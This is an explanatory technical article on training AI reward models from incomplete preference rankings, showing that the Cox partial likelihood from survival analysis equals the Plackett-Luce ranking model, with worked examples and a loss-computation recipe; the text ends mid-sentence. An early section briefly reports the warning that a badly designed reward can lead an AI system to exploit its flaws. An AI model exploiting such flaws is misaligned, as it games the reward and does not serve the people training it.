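# Training reward models on top-k and censored preference data with the Cox partial likelihood

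## Reward models, partial rankings and censored data

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and the network is trained to score the preferred responses higher than the others. Developers then train the AI system to produce high-scoring responses, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The judgements are often incomplete. An annotator who marks only the best of four responses leaves no record of how the other three compare. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has an older version of this problem, because many patients in a medical study are still alive when it ends. David Cox introduced one of its standard tools, the partial likelihood, in the 1970s. Nagpal (2025) points out in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*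 that the partial likelihood has the same form as the ranking model behind most reward models.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise. In a video game that number is the score, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is or how good a summary is. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as stand-ins for such goals, and warn that a badly designed reward can lead the system to exploit its flaws.

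In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to give responses absolute scores and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Annotators therefore usually compare responses, and the scores have to be inferred from the comparisons.

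The network gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). It is usually a language model with a small added linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this construction in detail.

The link between scores and choices is most often the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's share of the two strengths added together. Reward modelling sets the strength equal to exp(r), the exponential of the reward, which we can call the response's weight. Then

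P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) gives the second equality.

Training maximises the probability of the choices that people actually made. In practice this means minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. For one comparison with a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

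loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the network scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for the comparisons that the network gets most wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

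This loss is still commonly used. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies it to reward models trained on pairs of responses. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to longer rankings pervasive in language model post-training.

### What annotators record

Suppose an annotator compares four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, and picks each as the best with probability proportional to its weight. These four responses are the choice set. The weights add up to 8, so A comes first with probability 4/8, or 1/2, B with probability 1/4, and C and D with probability 1/8 each.

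The extension to rankings is the Plackett-Luce model. It builds a ranking one pick at a time: the annotator chooses the best response, sets it aside, chooses the best of those that remain by the same rule, and carries on until none is left. With two responses it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The same weights therefore give a probability to each of the common forms of preference data:

| Form | What the annotator records | Probability in the example | Pairwise orderings settled, out of six |
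|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | A over B, having seen only those two | 4/6 = 2/3 | 1 |
| Best of K (here K = 4) | A | 4/8 = 1/2 | 3 |
| Ordered top k (here k = 2) | A, then B | 1/2 × 2/4 = 1/4 | 5 |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 1/2 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 6 |

The last column shows how many of the six possible pairs among four responses the record orders. Choosing A as the best response orders the three pairs that include A. Naming B as the runner-up orders two more, which leaves only the pair of C and D unordered.

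Current datasets use different forms of preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which annotators chose one preferred response from four. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The PRISM dataset, on which *PRISM-X* (2026) builds, mixes forms within one conversation. Its 1,500 participants rated the opening responses of up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, and participants rated two responses at each later turn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses full rankings, to which it fits a Plackett-Luce model with a reward that is linear in each response's scores on a rubric.

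Developers tend to reduce preference data to pairs, whatever form annotators provide it in. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) describe a common practice in academic work, in which researchers score several responses with an existing reward model and keep only the highest and lowest. In the example, this would keep A and one of the two weakest responses but drop B, the second best, from the training data. Tang and Feng argue that such reductions discard information and may distort the underlying preferences.

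### Two early designs at OpenAI

The designs of two well-known projects at OpenAI show the choice a developer faces. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. Each query to a labeller had one prompt and four candidate responses, and the labeller picked the best. Four options made better use of a labeller's time than two, because reading and understanding the prompt is a fixed cost. If b is the chosen response, the loss for one query is

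loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)) ]

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which is needed for a loss that is to be minimised. The fraction is a softmax, a standard way of turning a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. It is the same as the "Best of K" probability in the table. All four scores enter the loss, but those of the three unchosen responses appear only in the denominator.

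For the style tasks, 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a model that human judges preferred to the original 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000. The labels were noisy. When the researchers judged the same four-way comparisons, on sentiment and on one of the summarisation tasks, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. A single "A is best" is therefore weak evidence even about A, and a model that treats choices as probabilistic suits such data better than one that treats them as facts about quality.

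*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, whose training recipe became a template for later chatbots. Its labellers instead ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 from four responses and 36 from nine, and trained on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss rather than fitting a ranking model.

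Their first reward model, trained on all the pairs shuffled into one dataset, overfitted after a single pass. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and each of the K responses appears in K − 1 of them, so a single pass trained the model on the same text repeatedly. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because the model had to score each response only once. A nine-way ranking took nine evaluations, instead of two for every pair. Lambert notes that the averaging also keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating the total loss.

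Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also trained reward models on data from some of the labellers. These models predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the preferences of held-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy.

InstructGPT therefore had the order of the lower responses, but getting it took more work per prompt. The 2019 project did not collect it. Whether pairs can replace the choice or ranking they came from is a separate statistical question, which the practical fix for overfitting does not resolve.

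### Patients who leave the study

Survival analysis deals with the time from a starting point to an event, such as a death, a relapse or the failure of a machine. Imagine a small study that follows five patients for up to twelve months after diagnosis:

| Patient | Months observed | Status when observation stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | died |
| 2 | 5 | moved away, contact lost |
| 3 | 8 | died |
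| 4 | 12 | alive at the close of the study |
| 5 | 12 | alive at the close of the study |

The event here is death. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among those who have not yet had it. The risk set at a given moment is the group of patients under observation who could still have the event. When patient 1 dies in month 3, the risk set contains all five patients. When patient 3 dies in month 8, it contains only patients 3, 4 and 5, because patient 1 has died and patient 2 is no longer under observation.

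Patients 2, 4 and 5 are right-censored, which means the researchers know only that these patients were still alive when observation stopped. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists three ways this happens: the study may end before the patient dies, the researchers may lose contact with the patient, or another event may make further follow-up impossible.

A censored record still carries information. Patients 4 and 5 outlived patient 3, though we can't tell from the data which of the two will live longer. Patient 2 outlived patient 1, but may have died before or after patient 3.

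Discarding such records makes survival look shorter than it is. If the researchers kept only the two patients with known dates of death, they would conclude that nobody survives eight months. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplies the fractions of the risk set still alive after each death. Here that gives a survival probability of 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the same error in a simulation of 1,000 patients with a censoring rate of about 31%. The true median survival time was 25. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 25.09, while excluding the censored patients gave 22.06.

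The method works only if censoring is independent, which means that, given everything observed so far, knowing that observation stopped doesn't help predict who among those remaining would have had the next event. Clark and colleagues give the counterexample of patients who withdraw from a trial because their condition is getting worse.

Truncation, unlike censoring, leaves some cases out of the data entirely. Suppose the study enrols people one month after diagnosis. A sixth patient who died in the second week never enrols and has no row in the table. In another simulation by Alligon and colleagues, 42.4% of the cases disappeared in this way. Late entry is a milder form of truncation. A patient who joins in month 6 belongs in the risk set at month 8 but not at month 3. Analysts who count that patient from the start make survival look better than it is, because a death before month 6 would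 have kept the patient out of the data.

A censored item is in the record but its time is unknown, while a truncated item is missing from the record. *Distorted correlations among censored data* illustrates both with the grades of American graduate students. Most admitted students get As, so their grades are censored and cannot separate the good from the very good. Rejected applicants are truncated because they have no grades. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives another example of truncation, in which records of power transformers begin in 1980 and omit units that had already failed.

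### When only "A is best" is on record

When these terms are applied to annotation, the items are responses and the event is the annotator picking one. An early event is usually a bad outcome in medicine, but here it marks a good response. If the risk set starts as A, B, C and D and recording stops after the annotator picks A, then B, C and D are right-censored, because the annotator saw them but had not picked them by then. If a filter had deleted a fifth response, E, before the annotator saw the list, E would be truncated, and the annotation would contain no record of it.

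Six full rankings are compatible with the annotation "A is best", one for each order of B, C and D behind A. They are not equally likely under the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. For example, A, B, C, D has probability 1/8, and A, C, D, B has probability 1/24. The six probabilities sum to 1/2, the probability that A comes first. That sum would still be 1/2 if B and C swapped weights, so this annotation alone provides no evidence that B is better than C.

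When we know only that A is best, any choice of loss function assumes something about what we can infer about B, C and D. The softmax loss of Ziegler and colleagues puts the three unchosen weights into one sum, while splitting the choice into pairs counts three separate wins for A.

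## Why the Cox partial likelihood is a ranking likelihood

The softmax probability of a single best choice is also the probability of winning a race. Suppose that each response in a choice set has an alarm clock, that the clocks run independently of one another, and that the annotator picks responses in the order in which their clocks ring. The clock of response i rings with hazard

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × exp(r_i)

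The factor exp(r_i) is the response's weight, written w_i. The factor h_0(t) is the baseline hazard, which is the same for all responses in the set and can change over time in any way. A clock with weight 4 is therefore always twice as likely to ring in the next instant as a clock with weight 2. The proportional hazards assumption is that this ratio stays constant over time.

The clocks are only a device for working out probabilities. They don't represent how long annotators take to decide, and nobody needs to record any times.

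### From clocks to rankings

Take the four responses A, B, C and D with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, and suppose that no clock has rung by time t. In the next very short interval, of length dt, the clock of response i rings with probability h_0(t) w_i dt. The chance that two clocks ring in the same interval is negligible, so the probability that any clock rings is the sum of these terms. If one does ring, the probability that it belongs to i is

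h_0(t) w_i dt / [h_0(t) (w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D) dt] = w_i / (w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D)

The baseline cancels, and the time t disappears with it. Whether the first ring comes early or late, it is A's with probability 4/8.

Once A has rung, the other three clocks are still silent and their hazards are what they were before. The same argument gives B the next ring with probability 2/4, and then C beats D with probability 1/2. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8, the Plackett-Luce probability of the order A, B, C, D. For K responses, if σ(m) is the response in position m of the ranking, the general formula is

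P(σ(1), …, σ(K)) = product over m = 1, …, K of w_σ(m) / (w_σ(m) + … + w_σ(K))

Each denominator is the sum of the weights of the responses in the risk set, which are the ones not yet picked. The last factor is always 1.

Cox's model gives each patient the same kind of hazard, a shared baseline multiplied by the exponential of a score. In the five-patient study described earlier, patients 1 and 3 died, and contact with patient 2 ended between the two deaths. The partial likelihood has one factor for each death:

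w_1 / (w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5) × w_3 / (w_3 + w_4 + w_5)

Patient 2's weight is in the first denominator but not in the second. The months don't appear, so the result would be the same if patient 3 had died in month 11 instead of month 8. *Spectral Survival Analysis* (Shi and Ioannidis, 2025) explains that the likelihood is "partial" because it describes the order of the events and leaves out their times. If each event is an annotator's pick instead of a death, and the annotator keeps picking until nothing is left, the partial likelihood is exactly the Plackett-Luce probability.

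In Cox's original model, the score is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, such as age and treatment. Shi and Ioannidis also describe DeepSurv, a later version that replaces the sum with a neural network and trains it by minimizing the negative log of the same likelihood. A reward model trained on rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss has the same structure, except that a language model produces the score.

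### The same model as noisy utility

We can also remove the baseline before the race starts by measuring time as the baseline hazard accumulated so far. This stretches some periods and shrinks others but never changes which clock rings first. In the new units, clock i has constant hazard w_i, so its ringing time T_i is exponential with mean 1/w_i. A's clock takes 0.25 units on average, B's takes 0.5, and C's and D's take 1 each. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (Ohigashi, Orihara and Sugasawa, 2026) uses this exponential race to connect the Cox and Plackett-Luce models.

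Logarithms turn the race into a contest of scores. If E_i is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, then T_i has the same distribution as E_i / w_i, and

−log T_i = r_i + ε_i, where ε_i = −log E_i

The noise term ε_i has a Gumbel distribution, so P(ε_i ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). An earlier ringing time has a larger negative logarithm, so picking responses in the order their clocks ring is the same as ranking them by r_i + ε_i, from highest to lowest.

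Economists call this a random utility model. The reward is the systematic part of a response's appeal, and the noise is everything else that affects a particular judgement. With two responses, only the difference between the noise terms matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model its logistic function.

According to *Generalizing the Elo rating system for multiplayer games and races* (Powell, 2023), John Yellott showed in 1977 that shifted Gumbel variables are the only ones that lead to the Plackett-Luce formula. Normally distributed noise gives a different model, which is harder to compute but usually produces similar results.

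Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, derive the sequence of picks from the utilities and stress that the sequence is only one interpretation. The utility model doesn't require people to choose the best item first and work downwards, so an annotator who fills in a ranking in some other order doesn't automatically violate it.

The model requires that the odds between two responses stay the same whatever else is in the set. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, trace the Plackett-Luce model to this condition, known as Luce's choice axiom. In the race, it holds because the clocks are independent, so removing one doesn't change the order of the others. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) notes that, as a result, it makes no difference whether someone ranked only the items in a choice set or ranked a longer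 list that was later cut down to them.

Near-duplicate responses are the standard problem for this model. If A has weight 4 and B has weight 2, B wins a third of the time. Adding a paraphrase of A, also with weight 4, lowers B's chance to 2/10, but an annotator who sees the paraphrase and the original as interchangeable should still choose B a third of the time. The model treats the clocks as independent, whereas the clocks of two near-duplicates should ring at almost the same time. Several samples from one language model can be this similar. Allison and Christakis accept that the condition sometimes fails, but defend the model as a reasonable approximation because models that relax the condition are typically hard to compute or identify. They add that the condition is no less plausible for rankings than for single choices, and that violations are easier to detect with rankings.

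### One stratum for each annotation

A medical study usually ranks all its patients together by event time, whereas preference data contain thousands of separate rankings, one for each judgement of one prompt. Survival analysis handles separate rankings by stratification, which gives each stratum its own risk sets and baseline hazard and multiplies the strata's partial likelihoods.

Suppose that one annotator picks A from the four responses to a request for a poem, and another picks E over F as the answer to a coding question. The stratified likelihood is

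w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D) × w_E / (w_E + w_F)

If we put all six responses in one stratum, F's weight would also appear in the denominator for A. Training would then lower the score of F, a piece of code, because someone preferred A, a poem, even though nobody had compared the two.

Separate baselines also absorb anything shared by the responses in one annotation, such as a difficult prompt or a strict annotator. A factor that multiplies every hazard in the stratum equally cancels, just as h_0(t) does.

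When two people judge the same four responses, their judgements also belong in separate strata. If one picks A and the other picks B, a single stratum would have two different first picks. In the random utility model, each judgement has its own noise draw, so both choices can come from the same rewards.

Allison and Christakis describe how to enter ranking data into software that fits Cox models. The analyst creates one record for each item a respondent ranked, enters the item's rank as its survival time, and uses the respondent's identification number as the stratum. Each of their respondents ranked one set of items, but a reward-model annotator judges many prompts, so the stratum has to be the annotation rather than the annotator.

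Small strata also avoid a problem that arises when training neural networks for medicine. Shi and Ioannidis explain that in an ordinary Cox model the loss for one death involves every patient still at risk, which may be most of the dataset. Training on small random batches of patients leaves out part of each risk set and biases the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. An annotation usually has fewer than ten responses, so they all fit in one batch. If each batch contains whole annotations, every term of the loss is complete and this bias does not arise.

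### A connection made several times

The two models originated in different fields. Luce published his choice axiom in 1959, and Plackett derived the ranking formula in a 1975 paper on permutations. Cox introduced the proportional hazards model in 1972 and the partial likelihood in 1975.

Economists and marketing researchers then developed the ranking model further and gave it new names. Allison and Christakis credit Beggs, Cardell and Hausman with introducing it to economics in a 1981 study of the potential demand for electric cars. Economists later called it the rank-ordered logit. Marketing researchers, working independently, called it the exploded logit because it splits a ranking into a series of choices. The blog post *Survey Statistics* gives the simplest case, in which a voter's ranking of three candidates becomes a choice among all three, followed by a choice between the remaining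 two.

Allison and Christakis (1994) pointed out that the ranking likelihood is identical to the partial likelihood for a set of ordered times. They wrote that nobody had previously recognised that standard survival programs could therefore fit ranking models. Their main example was a survey of 475 physicians about which life-sustaining treatments they were likely to withdraw. In *On a connection between the Bradley-Terry model and the Cox proportional hazards*, Su and Zhou (2006) showed that the stratified partial likelihood is the same as the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

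By 2019, fitting ranking models with Cox regression software was familiar enough that Turner and colleagues included it in a comparison of ranking packages. It worked but was slow when the data contained many distinct rankings. On 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, almost all of them distinct, a package built on a Cox routine took about 11 seconds, while their own specialised package took 1.4 seconds.

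In July 2025, Nagpal extended the connection to AI, covering both reward models and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability that the model in training gives to a response divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. If the constant is 1, the weight is this ratio, so a response that is twice as probable under the model in training as under the reference model has weight 2. The clock argument then applies unchanged.

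Nagpal describes the link between the Cox and Plackett-Luce models as "relatively little known". That may be fair for AI research, but the link had been in the statistical literature for three decades, and Nagpal cites neither Allison and Christakis nor Su and Zhou. What is new is that Nagpal applies the link to language models and warns that polarised preferences can violate the proportional hazards assumption.

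Ranking methods have since also been applied to survival analysis. Two months before Nagpal's paper, Shi and Ioannidis adapted a fast algorithm for fitting ranking models so that it could be used on survival data. Ohigashi and colleagues build two Bayesian versions of the Cox model by treating each death as the selection of one patient from the risk set. One version uses exponential clocks, and the other uses clocks that ring only at fixed ticks. Several of these clocks can ring at once, so the second version can handle patients with the same recorded time of death. The exponential version was relatively stable in simulations, while the version with ticks scaled better on a large real dataset. A ranking model with ticks could also represent an annotator who calls two responses equally good, an outcome that has probability zero under continuous clocks.

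### Which response goes first

In the race described above, the best response tends to ring first. Nagpal's version of the partial likelihood reverses this order by treating utility as the lifetime, where people prefer i to j if i has the higher utility. The risk set for item i contains every item whose utility is at least as high as i's. The item with the lowest utility therefore fails first, while all the others are still in the risk set, and the best item survives longest. A high score in this formula means a high hazard and an early failure, so it marks a bad response.

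The Plackett-Luce formula in the same paper starts with the best item and gives it a high score. It looks identical to the Cox partial likelihood, but the two match only if time is measured until a response is picked, so that a short time means high quality. One of Nagpal's examples of a utility, the running time of AI-generated code, fits this reading better because faster code is usually preferable.

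It might seem enough to keep utility as the lifetime and change the sign of the score. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) builds a ranking model in this way. At each step it eliminates one of the remaining items with probability proportional to exp(−r), the inverse of the weight, until only the best is left. In the example, the elimination rates of A, B, C and D are 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.75. To produce the ranking A, B, C, D, the model must eliminate D, then C, then B:

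1/2.75 × 1/1.75 × 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.139

The best-first probability of the same ranking is 0.125. The two models agree about every pair but not about larger sets:

| Outcome | Best-first | Worst-first |
|---|---|---|
| A ranks above B | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The full order is A, B, C, D | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| A comes top | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| B comes top | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| C comes top | 0.125 | 0.086 |
| A comes last | 0.043 | 0.091 |

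Changing the elimination rates can't make the worst-first model match the best-first model. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) cites a theorem of Luce's that, for three or more items, the two models give the same distribution only if every ranking is equally likely. They differ because the Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on one side, and reversing the ranking also reverses the noise. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) uses this difference with a related model. It reverses every ranking in the data, runs the same fitting procedure and treats the result as a separate model.

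The direction matters only when an annotation covers three or more responses. With a pair, the probability that B fails before A is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, which is also the probability that A is picked before B. Nagpal's equivalence therefore holds in either direction for Bradley-Terry reward models and for DPO trained on pairs.

It also changes what a reward model learns from a ranking. Powell calculates how far a rating should move after a contest between equally rated competitors, and the same calculation works for four responses that start with equal scores. In the best-first model, the pushes on the scores from first place to last are 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. In the worst-first model, they are 1.08, 0.08, −0.42 and −0.75. The largest push is therefore on the last-place response in best-first training and on the winner in worst-first training.

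There is some evidence for the worst-first model outside AI. Powell compared worst-first and best-first rating systems on 873 Formula One races between 1970 and 2021. The worst-first system gave the eventual winner a higher probability than the best-first system did in 76.3% of them. Powell attributes this to crashes and mechanical faults, which can put a strong driver last, and says the best-first system gives too much weight to such results. Ragain and Ugander found that worst-first models also fitted the sushi rankings slightly better. The direction of a ranking is easy to confuse, and the sushi dataset's documentation originally described it backwards.

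Neither result establishes how people judge AI responses. One glaring error might put an otherwise strong answer near the bottom of a ranking, much as a crash does to a good driver, which would favour the worst-first model. But when an annotator has to pick the best of four responses, the best-first model describes that choice, and the usual softmax loss is its negative log-likelihood.

### Why top-k data need the best-first direction

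The direction also determines whether an incomplete ranking counts as right-censored. Suppose that the annotator records A, then B, and stops. If the event is being picked, C and D are right-censored and stay in the denominators of both picks:

4/8 × 2/4 = 0.25

If the event is instead being eliminated, C and D have already had it, but in an unknown order. Survival analysts call such items left-censored. The likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible orders, D then C and C then D. Each has probability 0.139 in the example, so the total is about 0.277.

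Summing over the possible orders of the unranked responses is easy when there are two, but the number of orders grows quickly. If an annotator picks only the best of nine responses, the other eight have 40,320 possible orders. Powell gives a shorter formula for the probability that one item outlasts all the rest. It has 256 terms for nine responses, and the number of terms doubles with each extra item. Powell's code took about 0.4 seconds to calculate these probabilities for 20 competitors and about 14 seconds for 24. The best-first model needs only one fraction for any number of responses.

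For choice sets of four to nine, 256 terms would add little to the computation needed to run a language model, so computation alone doesn't rule out the worst-first model. But its likelihood for top-k data is no longer a Cox partial likelihood with right-censoring, and standard survival software would not fit it. If annotators mark only the worst response, the worst-first model has the simpler likelihood. It is a single fraction, 1/2.75 for D in the example, while the best-first likelihood is a sum over the possible orders of the responses ranked above D.

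## Fitting a reward model to top choices, ordered or unordered

In the best-first model, the likelihood of a top-k annotation has one softmax term for each pick. Let σ(1), …, σ(k) be the picked responses in order, and let W_U be the total weight of the responses that the annotator left unpicked. Then

P(σ(1), …, σ(k)) = product over m = 1, …, k of w_σ(m) / (w_σ(m) + … + w_σ(k) + W_U)

W_U is in every denominator because at each step the annotator could have picked any of the responses it covers. The likelihood has no term after the k-th pick.

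The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Each pick adds the logarithm of the total weight in the risk set, minus the reward of the response picked. In the running example, where A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, "A is best" has a loss of −log(1/2), or 0.69. "A, then B" has a loss of −log(1/2 × 2/4) = −log(1/4), or 1.39, and the full ranking A, B, C, D has a loss of 2.08. Longer annotations have higher losses because they describe more specific outcomes, so a higher average loss on a dataset with larger k doesn't mean the model fits it worse.

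With k = 1, the formula is the softmax loss that Ziegler and colleagues used. With k = K − 1, it covers a full ranking, since only one response is left for last place. Tang and Feng use the same likelihood to train a language model without a separate reward model. They write the loss for each pick as −log σ(−log s), where σ is the logistic function and s is the total weight of the responses left after the pick, divided by the weight of the picked response. When A is picked first, s is (2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, so σ(−log s) is again 1/2.

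### Why the unranked responses need no term of their own

We can also get the same number from complete rankings, but it takes more work. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, calls this the censored data approach. It assumes that the annotator has a complete ranking in mind and that we observe only part of it. The likelihood of the observed part is then the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it.

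For top-k data, this sum equals the product of k terms. The probability of each complete ranking that starts with the k picks is a product of K factors. The first k factors depend on the unpicked responses only through their total weight W_U, which doesn't depend on their order, so these factors can be taken outside the sum. For each ranking, the remaining factors multiply to give the Plackett-Luce probability of that order of the unpicked responses, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible orders.

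*Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings* (Albagli, 2026) proves the last step one position at a time. After A has been picked, the next response is B, C or D with probability 2/4, 1/4 or 1/4, respectively. Whichever it is, the probabilities of the two possible orders of the remaining pair add up to 1. The sum over all orders of B, C and D is therefore 2/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and "A is best" has probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The same argument works for any number of unpicked responses, starting from the last position and working upwards.

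Albagli also describes the corresponding case in survival analysis, where all censoring happens after the last observed event. Unlike patient 2 in the five-patient study, an unpicked response never leaves the risk set early, so it stays in all k denominators.

Marden's approach requires the number of picks recorded to be independent of the ranking. This is guaranteed if the developer asks every annotator for their top two, but may not hold if annotators decide where to stop.

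### What an unchosen response learns

The gradient of the loss shows how an annotation changes each score. For a single best choice, it is p_i − 1 for the chosen response and p_i for every other response, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to response i. If the model already has the weights in the example, "A is best" gives

A: −0.5, B: +0.25, C: +0.125, D: +0.125

Training moves each score against its gradient, so A's score rises and the other three fall. The four gradients sum to zero because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

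B's score falls twice as much as C's, even though B is the better response. The annotation doesn't compare B with C, and the difference comes entirely from the model's predictions. The model had given B a larger chance of winning than C, so B's failure to win calls for a larger correction.

These corrections balance out over many judgements. If annotators judged the same four responses repeatedly, B would win a quarter of the time. Each win would push its score up by 0.75 and each loss would push it down by 0.25, so the average push would be zero. B's score stays above C's because of the annotations in which B wins. Few prompts are judged often enough for the corrections to balance within one choice set, so a reward model depends on what it learns from similar responses to other prompts.

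A second pick provides some of this evidence directly. For "A, then B", the gradient is −0.5 for A, −0.25 for B, and +0.375 for both C and D. B's score now rises, because being picked second raises it more than losing to A lowers it.

The gradient for a response is its expected number of picks under the model minus its actual number. B had a 1/4 chance at the first pick and a 2/4 chance at the second, and it was picked once, so its gradient is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The same quantity with the sign reversed is the martingale residual, which survival analysts use to compare observed and expected deaths.

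### Computing the loss

A training program can calculate the loss for one annotation in six steps:

1. Run the reward model on all K responses to get their scores.
2. List the picked responses first, in order, and then the unpicked ones in any order.
3. Starting from the bottom of the list, add up the exponentials of the scores and take the logarithm of the running total at each position. This is a cumulative log-sum-exp, and standard libraries have a function that computes it without numerical overflow.
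4. Subtract each response's own score from the value at its position.
5. Replace the results for the unpicked responses with zero, which programmers call masking.
6. Add up what is left within the annotation, and then sum or average over annotations.

For "A, then B", the calculation looks like this:

| Response | Score | Cumulative log-sum-exp | Difference | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 2.08 | 0.69 | yes |
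| B | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | yes |
| C | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The two terms the mask keeps add up to 1.39. Without the mask, the loss is 2.08, which is the loss for the full ranking A, B, C, D. The model then learns to score C above D only because C came first in the list. The code raises no error, and if the list follows a regular order, such as the order in which a system generated the responses, the reward model will learn that order as a preference.

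Step 3 must stay within one annotation, because each annotation is its own stratum.

The same code can handle choice sets of different sizes, such as four and nine, in one batch if the program pads the shorter lists with dummy responses. These go at the bottom with a very large negative score, so they add nothing to the running totals, and the mask removes their own terms. A finite score is safer than minus infinity, because subtracting minus infinity from itself gives an undefined result.

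The mask also allows k to vary. In Marden's example, the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association, 5,141 voters named only a first choice, 2,462 ranked two of the five candidates, 2,108 ranked three and 5,738 ranked all five. Each ballot contributes one term for each pick, except the last place on a complete ballot. Mollica and Tardella (2016) write the log-likelihood for lists of mixed length this way in *PLMIX*, a software package for partial rankings.

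A developer with full rankings can also use only the top of each one. Allison and Christakis suggest this when there are signs that people ranked the lower items carelessly, but warn that it can waste a lot of information if the lower ranks were sound.

Nearly all the computation is in step 1. The language model processes K responses whatever k is, as it did when InstructGPT's developers split rankings into pairs, and the remaining steps are a few operations on K numbers. Memory can be a problem, because each denominator combines the scores of many responses and the program can't compute the gradient until it has them all. If nine long responses don't fit in memory together, the program can score them first, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each score, and then process the responses again one at a time. This gives the same gradient but requires running the model a second time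 on each response.

### When the picks have no order

Annotators may also pick several responses without ranking them, for example by marking two of the four as good. The manual for Stata's *cmrologit*, a program that fits ranking models, includes an example with both ranked and unranked choices. Human resources managers chose the six most suitable applicants from a list of fictitious candidates. One manager ranked all six, while another sorted them into the three best and three who were "still acceptable", without ranking those within either group.

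Suppose an annotator marks A and B as the best two, in no particular order. Survival analysts would call A and B tied events. If the annotator does prefer one of them but didn't say which, the likelihood is the sum over the two possible orders:

P(A, then B) + P(B, then A) = 4/8 × 2/4 + 2/8 × 4/6 = 0.250 + 0.167 = 0.417

With d unordered picks there are d! orders to add up. This is 24 for four picks, but for 20 it is more than 10^18. Albagli shows that the sum equals a shorter formula, which economists already knew under the name multichoice logit. For two picks it is

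1 − W_U / (W_U + w_A) − W_U / (W_U + w_B) + W_U / (W_U + w_A + w_B)

With W_U = 2, this is 1 − 2/6 − 2/4 + 2/8 = 0.417. The first fraction is the probability that some unpicked response beats A, and the second is the probability that some unpicked response beats B. The last term adds back the cases in which an unpicked response beats both, which the formula has subtracted twice. With d picks, the formula has 2^d terms, so four picks need 16. Because the terms alternate in sign, rounding errors can matter when the answer is very small. Adding up the probabilities of the possible orders avoids this because every term is positive.

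Large groups need another method. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, start from the noisy utility version of the model, in which the annotation means that the lowest utility among the picked items is above the highest among the unpicked. This turns the sum into a single integral:

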